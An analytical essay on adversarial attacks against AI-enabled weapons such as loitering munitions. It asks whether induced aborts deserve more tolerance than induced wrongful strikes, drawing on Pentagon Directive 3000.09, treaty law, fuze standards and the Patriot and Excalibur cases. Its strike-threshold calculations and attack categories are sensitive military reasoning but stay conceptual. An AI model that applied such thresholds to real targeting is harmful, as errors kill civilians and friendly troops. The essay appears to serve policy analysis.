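# Adversarial attacks on AI-enabled weapons: should induced aborts be tolerated more than induced wrongful strikes?

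## Two ways to defeat an AI-enabled weapon

An AI-enabled weapon uses software, usually trained on large sets of examples, to help find, identify, track or attack a target. Some only steer themselves onto a target that a person has chosen, while others also choose the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Armed forces want many more such weapons. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives a new US command for drones and robotic systems until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operating capability.

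Opponents will try to make these weapons go wrong. An adversarial attack is any deliberate act with that aim, such as jamming a signal, sending a false one (spoofing), setting out decoys, breaking into the software, or altering how an object looks to a camera. The attack can cause denial, in which the weapon fails to hit a valid target because it misses, aborts or refuses, or an induced engagement, in which the weapon selects and strikes something its commander did not intend to strike. Anyone who argues that the weapon is fit to field has to decide how much of each to accept, and on what evidence.

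### A radar near a village

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it with a warhead. The target is an enemy air-defence radar on a low hill. A village lies a kilometre away, and a friendly platoon is advancing on the far side of the hill. The commander has drawn a search box on the map, and the drone's software scores each object in the box for how closely it matches the expected type of radar. The drone dives only if the score clears the engagement threshold, which is how confident the system must be that a target is valid before it may strike. Nobody confirms the dive, because the enemy is jamming the radio link.

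Weapons much like this one exist. The Israeli Harpy could already find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which also describes the Russian V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly go from search to strike with no operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Operators had directed it to the station, and its onboard software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises. The case suggests that drones used in combat already choose their final targets on board, although it concerns a human decision to send a drone at a petrol station rather than an enemy's interference with the drone.

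The munition falls into the stricter US category because the commander in the example named a type of radar and an area rather than a particular radar. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and under the directive a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, does not count as a specific target group. The munition would therefore need approval, based on a written case, from three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review for urgent military need.

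### What an attack can cause

The enemy now attacks the munition. Seven things can follow, and the table gives each of them its name.

| What the munition does | Immediate result | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Starts its dive, then breaks off | Radar survives; an armed drone is still in the air | Denial, by induced abort |
| Never accepts the radar as a valid target | Radar survives; an armed drone is still in the air | Denial, by induced abort (a refusal) |
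| Dives and hits empty ground | Radar survives | Denial, by a miss |
| Dives on a dummy radar | Radar survives; munition wasted | Induced engagement |
| Loses its target or its way and comes down elsewhere | Radar survives; people may die | Denial, with a diverted weapon |
| Dives on the friendly platoon | Soldiers on its own side die | Induced engagement and wrongful strike |
| Dives on a truck or a house in the village | Civilians die | Induced engagement and wrongful strike |

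A wrongful strike is any strike on a civilian, a protected object or a friendly force, whatever caused it. The two effects can therefore overlap, because a denial that diverts a weapon from its target becomes a wrongful strike if the weapon happens to land on a village house instead of empty ground.

A dummy radar, by contrast, makes the software select the wrong target, so the enemy has steered the weapon rather than stopped it. If the dummy stands in an empty field, the only loss is a munition and a chance to hit the real radar. If it stands beside a village school, the same error kills people.

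Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault or an attack leads it to the less harmful state, which for a weapon usually means no strike. But a drone that aborts its dive still has a live warhead and a limited battery, and it must come down somewhere. A fail-safe design for this munition must therefore also cover what happens after the abort.

The engagement threshold affects how hard each attack is. If the munition strikes at any score of 0.90 or above, the enemy must lower a real radar's score below 0.90 to prevent a strike on it, or raise a village truck's score to at least 0.90 to induce one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 makes the truck harder to pass off as a radar but the radar easier to hide. Both attacks remain possible, and the higher threshold doesn't protect the truck if the enemy can get the software to score it at 0.999.

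### An error table, and what falls outside it

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) includes a table that sorts errors in nearly this way. The paper proposes a communications network through which hospitals, aid convoys and other protected parties can identify themselves to armed forces. An attacker might make the protective symbol on a hospital unreadable to a drone's software, so that the hospital is mistaken for a military target, or mark a tank as protected, so that the drone leaves it alone. The paper proposes detecting such attacks by checking sources against each other. For example, a tank bearing a red cross could be identified by its outline, the absence of an official beacon, and satellite images of military hardware massing at its location. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues expect such methods to work "with a high degree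 of confidence", but the paper is conceptual and leaves trials for later.

An appendix to the paper covers what happens when an operator and a machine each judge whether an object is protected and either can forbid the strike.

| The object really is | Operator takes it for | Machine takes it for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Correct protection |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Correct protection; the operator forbids the strike |
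| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Correct protection; the machine blocks the strike |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protection failure |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | False protection; objective not achieved |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | False protection; the operator forbids the strike |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | False protection; the machine blocks the strike |
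| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Objective achieved lawfully |

Because both the operator and the machine must approve a strike, this arrangement reduces wrongful strikes but also blocks more valid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each wrongly clears a protected object one time in ten and that their errors are independent. A protection failure then happens one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If each also wrongly protects a valid target one time in ten, false protection happens 19 times in a hundred (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

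An attacker can remove that independence. If an enemy changes what the drone's camera picks up, the change affects both the software and an operator watching the same video, and in the worst case the error rate rises from one in a hundred back to one in ten. In the radar example, no operator is on the link to check the machine's decision, so the overall error rate is the machine's own.

The larger problem is that the table covers what the object is but not where the weapon ends up. In the case of the jammed munition, the radar is not protected, but the software under attack classifies it as protected. The table lists this result as "false protection", with the military objective not achieved. If the munition then comes down on a house in the village, the table does not include that harm. It therefore treats every strike that does not happen as harming only the plans of the force that launched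 the weapon.

Two of the other outcomes also fit the table poorly. A dummy radar is not protected, and if operator and machine both treat it that way, the outcome counts as a success in the table even though the real radar is still transmitting. The friendly platoon is not protected in the legal sense that Devitt and colleagues use, so a strike on it does not clearly belong in any row. They designed the table for errors of decision, and a crash is not a decision, but the gap matters when someone uses the table to assess the harm an abort causes.

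### The official definitions

The directive's glossary defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include both accidents, such as human error, software coding errors and communications breakdown, and attacks, such as enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. An unintended engagement is a narrower category, in which force is used on people or things that the commander or operator never meant to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

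Under these definitions, a jammed munition that never dives has failed, and one that dives on a village truck has both failed and carried out an unintended engagement. Read literally, the definitions also place a munition that hits a dummy radar in both categories, since nobody meant to target a dummy. The diverted weapon is again hard to classify. If a drone falls out of the sky onto a house, the wording does not settle whether this is collateral damage beyond what the commander intended or not a use of force against anybody.

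The Department of Defense treats the two kinds of failure differently. The stated purpose of its directive is to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the directive has no special term for a weapon that an enemy has merely stopped. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended must terminate it or ask an operator, but never engaging targets is not an acceptable way to lower the risk.

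This text may no longer govern US weapons in December 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days. The memorandum dates from 5 June, according to the US privacy group EPIC's notice *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the update was due by about 3 September. On 24 July Just Security described it as still pending. Vincent's 2 December article on the new command's deadlines does not mention a revised directive, and no news of one seems to have appeared by then. The department may have missed its deadline or revised the text without publicity. The 2023 definitions remain useful in either case because they show how the department has divided up the problem.

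### Evidence about chance and evidence about an enemy

A statistical acceptance test runs a weapon on sampled cases to support a claim, at a stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a stated limit. The simplest version counts clean sorties, meaning those without a wrongful strike. If the true rate of wrongful strikes were p per sortie, the chance of seeing none in n independent sorties would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the number of clean sorties needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below p. A limit of one in a hundred requires 299 clean sorties, and a limit of one in a thousand requires 2,995. Much of the larger sample would probably have to come from simulation because live testing would use so many munitions.

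The arithmetic works only if the sorties resemble the ones the weapon will fly in war, and an enemy has good reason to make those different. Suppose one scene in a million, with some odd combination of light, angle and clutter, makes the software score a truck as a radar. Random testing over 299 sorties will almost certainly miss that scene. But an enemy who discovers it can stage it, and the rate that matters is then how often the staging works.

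Worst-case evidence is about that second rate, which measures the failures a capable attacker can cause rather than those that occur by chance. Let fail(x) equal 1 if the weapon commits a wrongful strike in scene x and 0 if it does not. The acceptance test estimates the average of fail(x) over scenes drawn from ordinary use. Worst-case evidence concerns the average, over the same scenes, of the highest value of fail that the attacker can produce by altering the scene in any way available to them. The second average can never be lower than the first, because the attacker can always leave the scene alone, and the first does not limit how much higher the second can be.

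Evidence of this kind is harder to collect. Testers can attack the weapon as an enemy would. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one may reflect the testers' limited skill and budget as well as the weapon's resistance. Mathematicians can sometimes supply a robustness certificate, a proof that no input change within a stated limit can change the output. The certificate does not cover attacks outside that limit.

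Official language falls between the two ideas. The White House defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is close to what an acceptance test measures. Its definition of robustness extends to performance outside the intended operating conditions, but this is different from performing against an opponent who chooses the conditions. The directive comes closer by requiring that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Someone must then judge how much an enemy can realistically do and defend that judgment.

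A greater tolerance for induced aborts should be defended in an assurance argument, a structured set of claims and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For a munition, the top claim might be that it is acceptable against air-defence radars at least a kilometre from any village, under jamming up to a given strength. The narrower claims supporting this would be that the munition hits valid targets often enough to be worth launching, that it rarely strikes anything else by chance, that an enemy cannot make it do so, and that after an abort it comes down where it will hurt nobody. Each claim needs its own evidence and rests on assumptions a reviewer can attack, for example that the test range resembled the place where the munition will be used. The people who approve the weapon can require stronger evidence for some claims than for others.

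Armed forces must decide whether they may accept that an enemy can often make an AI-enabled weapon miss, abort or refuse, while demanding much stronger evidence that the enemy cannot make it strike a civilian, a friendly unit or another wrong target. One position is that they may, because an army can usually try again after a failed strike but cannot undo a wrongful one. A second is that resistance to induced failures needs its own demanding standard, because a radar that survives endangers the soldiers who counted on its destruction, and a weapon that is stopped may come down on a village. A third is that no test evidence is enough to rule out induced wrongful strikes, so armed forces should restrict where, when and against what they use such weapons.

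## The case for tolerating aborts and demanding more against wrongful strikes

People who hold this position accept that an induced abort is a real loss. They argue that an army can plan around a weapon that its enemy often stops, provided it knows roughly how often, but not around one that the enemy can turn on a village. They would therefore hold the radar munition to two standards. If test sorties under the expected jamming showed that six munitions in ten reach the radar, officials could accept that rate and tell commanders to launch more of them. But they would refuse approval without worst-case evidence that no enemy can make the munition dive on a truck or on the friendly platoon.

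### What each mistake costs

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. A bullet hit one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

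Nobody could take those shots back, whereas a platoon that holds its fire for a minute can usually still fire afterwards. Ramos thinks that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, presumably by making him stop. But stopping would also have been risky, since the enemy fighters might really have been where his men thought they were.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the second chance. Let p be the probability that the object in front of the weapon is a valid target, B the benefit of hitting a valid target, and H the harm of hitting a protected one. Let r be the chance that the army gets a valid target later anyway after an abort, and assume for simplicity that the later attempt never hits the wrong thing. Striking now gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. Aborting still gains B with probability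 p × r. Striking is then the better choice only if

p(1 − r)B > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + (1 − r)B).

Suppose the harm of a wrongful strike is nine times the benefit of a correct one. If aborted targets are lost permanently (r = 0), the weapon should strike whenever p exceeds 0.90. If the army catches nine in ten aborted targets later (r = 0.9), the threshold rises to about 0.989. The position can therefore hold even if aborts do significant harm, as long as wrongful strikes do more and most aborts only delay the strike.

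The doubtful quantity is r, because an enemy who can reliably stop one munition can probably stop the next. If the enemy had an independent 50% chance of stopping each of three munitions, at least one would get through 87.5% of the time. If a single jammer has a 50% chance of stopping all three and otherwise stops none, the chance that any get through is only 50%, however many the army launches. Supporters can reply that a commander whose drones keep aborting may send artillery or aircraft instead. This is a good answer where those are within range.

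Shared weaknesses also make induced engagements worse. Armed forces will probably field many copies of the same software, and an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest. A whole salvo achieves nothing if the attack causes aborts, but it can go to the wrong place if the attack induces engagements. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), then an analyst of autonomy on the US Joint Staff, distinguishes cyber-attacks that disable a function the mission depends on from the worst case, in which an enemy takes control of the weapon.

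In 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots, a partial precedent that involved no attacker. The operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it shot down another aircraft. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* contrasts this with an autonomous weapon beyond its operators' reach, which could keep attacking after a malfunction or hack until it ran out of ammunition. A remote off-switch would help only if the radio link worked and the software still responded to commands. The article concludes that designers should aim for systems that fail safe, since some failures will always occur.

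The best part of the harm argument is probably that a munition that has stopped attacking leaves its commander a choice about what to do next, while one under enemy influence may not. This point doesn't depend on a wrongful strike always being worse than a missed one, and a single surviving radar can lead to more deaths than a single stray munition. The argument does assume that the stopped munition comes down harmlessly, and it may not.

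### Doubt and the duty to cancel

Treaty law already treats the two errors unequally. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that binds 174 states, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one (Article 50(1)). If they doubt whether a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not (Article 52(3)).

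Article 57(2)(b) extends this caution to attacks that have already begun. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack on learning that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. None of these three provisions requires an attack, so an attacker who wrongly spares an enemy truck has not violated them.

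The United States has not joined the treaty, and for years the Pentagon's lawyers rejected the presumption. In their 2015 Law of War Manual, they claimed that customary international law, which binds states through their settled practice, does not presume that persons or objects are civilian. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway, Marty Lederman and Michael Schmitt called that claim "clearly mistaken" in 2016, as Schmitt recounts in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Department of Defense reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a "legal duty to presume" that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. No later revision seems to have undone the change.

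Some military lawyers did not welcome the new manual's presumption of civilian status. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), explained the worry behind the old text that a presumption would show enemies that US forces hesitate, and that fighters might exploit it by mixing with civilians. Another critic, in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, objected that the manual gives no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argued that the change could endanger both groups. The worry about exploitation applies at least as strongly to a weapon that aborts when uncertain, because an enemy can deliberately cause the uncertainty.

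Schmitt supports the presumption but rejects the idea that any doubt at all forbids an attack. The revised manual likewise lets commanders attack with some doubt left if they judge the available information in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Schmitt thinks a single fixed level of certainty is too simple, and he would ask what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. On this standard, the attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake is expected to harm more civilians.

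An engagement threshold of 0.90 is such a fixed level. The radar munition applies it to every object in the search box, whether the nearest house is ten metres away or a thousand. A commander could come closer to the legal test by setting a different threshold for each mission, low for a radar that is shooting down aircraft from an empty hill and high for one beside a school. The formula above supports this, since a more valuable target raises B and greater danger to civilians raises H.

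The law supports the position less directly than it may seem. The presumption covers only civilians and civilian objects, so the case for protecting soldiers from their own side's munitions has to rest on harm and policy. These rules also apply to people deciding on attacks, and don't specify how strong the test evidence for a weapon must be.

Supporters can close some of that gap. Suppose the army learns that an enemy can make the munition's software score village trucks as radars. The commander then has a reason to doubt every high score, including the correct ones, and can't easily meet the duty to verify targets by pointing to the score. Evidence that the software resists such deception is part of what makes the score believable. Induced aborts have no similar connection to the presumption, because a false low score only leads the munition to spare something.

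The duty to cancel applies once the error "becomes apparent". With the radio link jammed, only the munition's software can observe the target in the last minute of flight, so if an adversarial attack has fooled that software, the error will never become apparent to anyone who could cancel. The duty is useful when the identification is uncertain and the score drops as the munition approaches, but it does very little against successful deception. Supporters therefore want strong evidence before the launch.

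### The Pentagon's rule for a weapon that exceeds its limits

Directive 3000.09 comes close to making this position policy. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or ask an operator. The three senior officials who review an autonomous weapon before formal development must verify that its design meets this rule.

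The radar munition cannot get operator input because the enemy is jamming its link, so it can only terminate the engagement. If the army limited it to forty minutes and a set area, and jamming keeps it from finding the radar in that time, the rule requires it to stop. An enemy who can delay a weapon can therefore make it abort, and the people who wrote the rule must have accepted some induced aborts as a result.

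A machine can check time and position, at least roughly, with a clock and a navigation system. It is harder for it to check whether an object is really a truck. If an attack deceives a munition into identifying something as a truck with a score of 0.95, inside its box and its forty minutes, the munition has broken no limit that it can detect and will carry on. The rule makes a weapon stop when it detects a problem, but it offers no protection when the attack has hidden the problem. Supporters of this position want the most evidence in that case.

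The directive requires officials who set testing standards to pay particular attention to unintended engagements, and it requires testing to be as demanding as the potential consequences of those engagements warrant. After a weapon is fielded, the responsible service must watch for changes in its software or surroundings that call for more testing to show that it will still avoid unintended engagements.

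Although a jammed weapon counts as a failure, the Department of Defense's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives". Read literally, this requires developers to minimise only unintended engagements, and to keep other failures low enough for the weapon to do its job.

The directive supports giving wrongful strikes more attention, but it doesn't justify a weak standard against denial. Each of its testing provisions covers interference by unauthorised parties as well as unintended engagements, and a jammer that only stops a weapon is still interfering with it. The directive also requires AI-based weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, with no exemption for attacks that cause aborts. It sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though one under secretary is to oversee work on them.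 The wording may change, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 also requires a review of the directive every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes.

Designers must also follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general system safety method for finding and reducing the risk of mishaps. Under the directive's definition of weapon safety rules, mishaps include unintended death or injury, occupational illness, unintended damage to or loss of equipment or property, and unintended damage to the environment. A munition that dives on the friendly platoon is clearly a mishap.

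Whether an abort counts as a mishap depends on what happens next. If the munition breaks off its dive, flies back and lands, there is no mishap, because nobody has died or lost equipment. If it runs out of battery and falls on a house, the damage to the house makes it a mishap. A crash in an empty field is arguable, because the army didn't mean to lose the munition there but had meant to destroy it anyway. Commanders care most about the case where the target radar survives and helps to shoot down a friendly aircraft an hour later. The aircrew's deaths are unwanted, but safety engineers would normally count them as a combat loss because an enemy caused them on purpose.

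A plain abort therefore mostly falls outside mishap accounting. This is weak support for tolerating aborts, because the standard covers accidental harm and other requirements cover failed missions. The exclusion doesn't show that anyone compared the two harms and found one smaller.

Hall describes a safety review with the same focus. Before the Pentagon starts developing a new weapon, its process for setting requirements is meant to minimise catastrophic failures and critical mishaps that could lead to an unintended engagement. Hall also points out that troops won't use an autonomous weapon they don't trust to act when it should. A weapon that aborts nine times in ten could therefore satisfy every safety reviewer and still go unused.

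### Fuzes and nuclear weapons

Engineers made a similar trade in fuzes long before weapons used AI. A fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, has to keep the warhead from exploding in the depot, on the truck and in the gun barrel, and then make it explode at the target. Its safety mechanism prevents detonation until it senses a launch. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing and the spin of the shell can serve as two separate signs of a launch.

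The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* limits how often this mechanism may fail. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, it may fail to prevent arming or detonation in at most one in a million fuzes. Before a tube-launched munition leaves its tube, it may fail to prevent arming in at most one in 10,000. The current edition is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). *MIL-STD-1316F Requirements*, a briefing on the planned changes, lists new definitions, switches and tests but no new failure rates, so the limits have probably survived.

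The standard covers only safety. Each munition's own requirements set how often its fuze must work at the target, and these are far looser. If an army accepted one dud in a hundred, for example, it would expect 10,000 of every million shells to fail to explode, and at most one to arm or go off before anyone fired it. An artillery officer would probably find that ratio normal, even though duds also kill people who find them later.

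Designers of nuclear weapons apply the same logic with higher stakes. The Walske criteria, which the Pentagon adopted in 1968, limit the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation separately from the requirement that the weapon work when ordered. Designers try to meet this limit with two kinds of component. A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators unless it receives a signal so distinctive that a short circuit or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Engineers build it to keep blocking the energy through a severe fire or crash. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, and engineers choose it to fail permanently under less stress than would break the strong link.

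In a burning aircraft, then, the weak link should give out while the strong link still holds, so the bomb becomes a dud before its safety barrier can fail. The designers deliberately made the weapon easy to disable, giving up some chance that it would work after an accident in exchange for much stronger assurance that the accident would not set it off. An induced abort is a similar outcome, except that an enemy causes it and can choose when.

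That difference limits the precedent. By the formula for clean sorties in the opening section, showing by trial alone that a safety mechanism fails less than once in a million times would take about three million trials without a failure, at 95% confidence. Developers instead calculate the rate and verify it by test and analysis as far as they practically can. If a fuze has two safety features that fail independently, each once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. Testers then need only 2,995 clean trials of each feature.

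That shortcut works only if the safeguards are independent. *MIL-STD-1316E* therefore forbids designs that are susceptible to common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, and any design in which a single failure could defeat the safety system before arming begins. Engineers can often show that an accidental common cause is unlikely, but an enemy will look for one. If two safeguards rely on the same camera, the calculated one-in-a-million probability may be meaningless.

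The signals differ as well. A fuze senses the forces of its own launch, which its designers understand and an enemy can hardly imitate from a distance. The radar munition has to recognise objects on ground that the enemy controls, so part of its evidence comes from the enemy. Engineers designed the special signal for a nuclear weapon's strong links to be improbable in an accident, while custodians rely on guards, locks and codes to keep a knowledgeable thief from using the weapon.

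The fuze limits also stop applying sooner than the argument requires. They cover a munition from the factory until it is a safe distance away or friendly forces no longer need protection from it. If a shell arms and flies correctly but lands on a school, its fuze has still met the standard. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore a precedent for protecting an army's own gunners from accidents, and it applies only by analogy to protecting civilians from an enemy's deception.

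The design method does carry over. Fuze engineers set separate limits for the two ways a fuze can fail, make the limit on the dangerous failure much stricter, and add a separate mechanism to prevent it. The radar munition could similarly have a device that takes no input from the camera and keeps the warhead from arming outside the commander's box. To make the munition destroy a house in the village, a kilometre away, an enemy would have to fool the recognition software and also defeat that device. The device would not protect a villager who drives a truck through the box.

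## The case for counting a weapon that fails to strike as a danger too

A munition that never attacked would never hit a village, but in Directive 3000.09 the Department of Defense does not accept "never engaging targets" as a way to minimise failure. People who want a demanding standard against induced aborts ask why officials should then accept a weapon that an enemy can make useless from outside. If jamming causes nine in ten radar munitions to abort, the commander has something close to the weapon that the directive forbids, while a platoon still depends on it.

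The directive doesn't specify how many aborts are too many. Officials write the mission objectives a weapon must meet, and they could set one that six hits in ten would satisfy.

### The exemption for defensive weapons

The directive does treat slowness to fire as a problem in one place. Weapons that defend a base, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need the senior officials' approvals that the radar munition would. A saturation attack involves more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one at a time. If twenty missiles approach a ship together, its crew cannot approve twenty shots in the few seconds available, so the defensive gun fires unless somebody stops it.

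The directive gives no reason for the exemption. A plausible reason is that people on the base or ship would die while the weapon waited. That can't be the whole reason, because the department also exempts weapons that defend its deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

The exemption covers weapons that select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, and that let an operator step in and end an engagement. Before development and again before fielding, officials must document that the weapon qualifies. Fewer people must approve these weapons, but the directive's testing requirements, including realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, still apply in full.

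The radar munition would not qualify for the exemption, because it is an offensive weapon and nobody can supervise it once the enemy has jammed its link. The exemption supports a strong standard against denial only by showing that the department considers holding fire dangerous in some settings.

### A battery that did not fire

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery covering the area did not launch. Nobody had attacked its software. In its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the system's clock.

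When the Patriot's radar picked up a fast-moving object, the software calculated where a missile at that speed should appear next and searched only a window around that point. If the object was in the window, the system kept tracking it; otherwise, it dropped the object as a false alarm.

The software counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer stored a slightly smaller number, and the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the clock was about 0.34 seconds behind. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The auditors calculated that the window had shifted by 687 metres, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

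The crew got no warning that the system had discarded a real missile. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier, and programmers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

Failing to fire is safe for a fuze in a depot but not for a Patriot battery under missile attack. An enemy who could hide a missile from the battery's software would cause the same failure as the clock error at Dhahran in 1991, and could choose when it happened.

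A working Patriot battery might have missed the Scud anyway. In a second report in 1992, the General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements in the war. Poor records partly explain that figure, so it isn't a measured success rate. The harm from the battery's failure to fire is the 28 deaths multiplied by the chance that an interceptor would have prevented them, and nobody knows that chance.

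Making the battery fire whenever there was doubt would not have been safe either. In 2003, Patriots also misidentified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, and shooting down a crewed aircraft endangers people as well as equipment.

### A shell that stopped hitting

Supporters of tolerance can answer that Dhahran concerns defence, and that when an attacking weapon fails, its user may be able to try again. But the second attempt can also fail if it meets the same jamming as the first, as happened with Excalibur, a US artillery shell that steers by GPS to coordinates its gunners enter.

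Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute think tank told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but that Russian jamming had cut the rate to 6% after six weeks. The Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 that the rate had fallen below 10% over a period of months and that Ukraine's forces had stopped using the shell. Neither account included the underlying data, and they differ on how fast the rate fell, but both describe a very large decline.

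If a commander fires three shells at a target, each with an independent 70% chance of hitting, at least one hits 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). If jamming cuts each shell's chance to 6%, at least one of the three hits 17% of the time, and the commander would need 38 shells for a 90% chance of a hit. Even that is optimistic, because a jammer near the target affects every shell, so their chances aren't independent. The gun crew also has to stay in place and keep firing while enemy radars trace the shells back to them. If the jamming never stops, the jammed area can become a sanctuary for the enemy.

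The case for tolerating aborts relied on commanders knowing roughly how often the enemy would stop their weapons. On Patt's figures, a commander who trusted the original rate would have been wrong by a factor of more than eleven within six weeks. An acceptance test before the war could have accurately measured that rate at 70% without showing how quickly it would become outdated. A standard against denial would therefore need its own worst-case evidence, from testers who try to stop the weapon with whatever jamming the enemy has or could soon build, and a date by which they must test again.

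The Excalibur example has limits. The shell has no AI and does not select targets, so jamming could make it miss but couldn't make it choose a village truck. An AI-enabled munition that navigates by camera would not need GPS, which is one reason armies want such munitions, although the enemy could then attack the camera instead. Ukraine also had unguided shells and drones to use in place of Excalibur. For the radar munition, the loss depends on whether another weapon can reach the hill.

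### When to strike

A simple rule shows how much turns on the harm that a surviving target does. Let p again be the probability that the object is a valid target, and let V be the value of hitting one. Let L be the loss from a wrongful strike and D the loss from leaving a valid target alone, such as the aircraft that a surviving radar helps to shoot down. If the weapon strikes, the average result is pV − (1 − p)L. If it holds fire, the average result is −pD, because sparing a protected object costs nothing. The weapon should strike only if

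pV − (1 − p)L > −pD, which rearranges to p > L / (L + V + D).

Take L = 99 and V = 1. All the numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Loss from leaving a valid target alone (D) | Strike only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.66 |
| 98 | 0.50 |

The calculation in the previous section counted an abort only as a gain that the army lost or got later. D adds the damage that the target does in the meantime. A second munition may destroy the radar ten minutes later, but it can't undo the loss of an aircraft before then. The confidence that the weapon needs before striking falls from 99% when D is zero to 66% when D is 50, although a wrongful strike is equally bad in both cases.

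The two sides mostly disagree about D. Supporters of tolerance put it near zero, because a commander who knows that the radar has survived can reroute aircraft or send something else. Opponents point to cases like Dhahran, where nobody knew that the defence had failed and there was no time for another attempt. Both can be right about different missions, because D is small when a radar has nothing to shoot at that week and large when it is tracking two helicopters full of soldiers. Laboratory tests cannot measure D, so somebody has to estimate it, probably the people who want to strike.

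An extreme case shows why that matters. Count only deaths, and suppose that a Patriot interceptor always hits. A battery detects an object that is either a Scud heading for 28 soldiers or a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. L is then 2, D is 28, and V is zero because D already counts the lives saved. The threshold is 2 / 30, or about 0.067, so under the rule the battery should fire even when the object is fourteen times as likely to be the aircraft. Over fifteen such decisions, it would on average stop one Scud and shoot down fourteen friendly aircraft, saving 28 soldiers and killing 28 people in the aircraft. The arithmetic is correct, but no air force would fly over that battery, and the calculation leaves out how an army is affected when pilots fear their own side's missiles.

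An attack that stops the weapon causes a loss of V + D for each valid target, and an attack that induces a wrongful strike causes a loss of L. Suppose the enemy can stop the munition six times in ten. With V at 1 and D at 50, the average loss is 30.6 per radar (0.6 × 51). With D at zero, it is 0.6. If the enemy can also induce a wrongful strike on one in every hundred village trucks the munition passes, the average loss with L at 99 is 0.99 per truck.

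Which weakness does more harm then depends on how many trucks the munition meets for every radar. With D at 50 and one truck for every radar, the aborts do about thirty times as much harm as the wrongful strikes. With a hundred trucks for every radar, the wrongful strikes do about three times as much harm as the aborts. An official who accepts a high abort rate because each abort does little harm has to check both how much harm each one does and how often aborts will happen.

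### Delay as a risk in current policy

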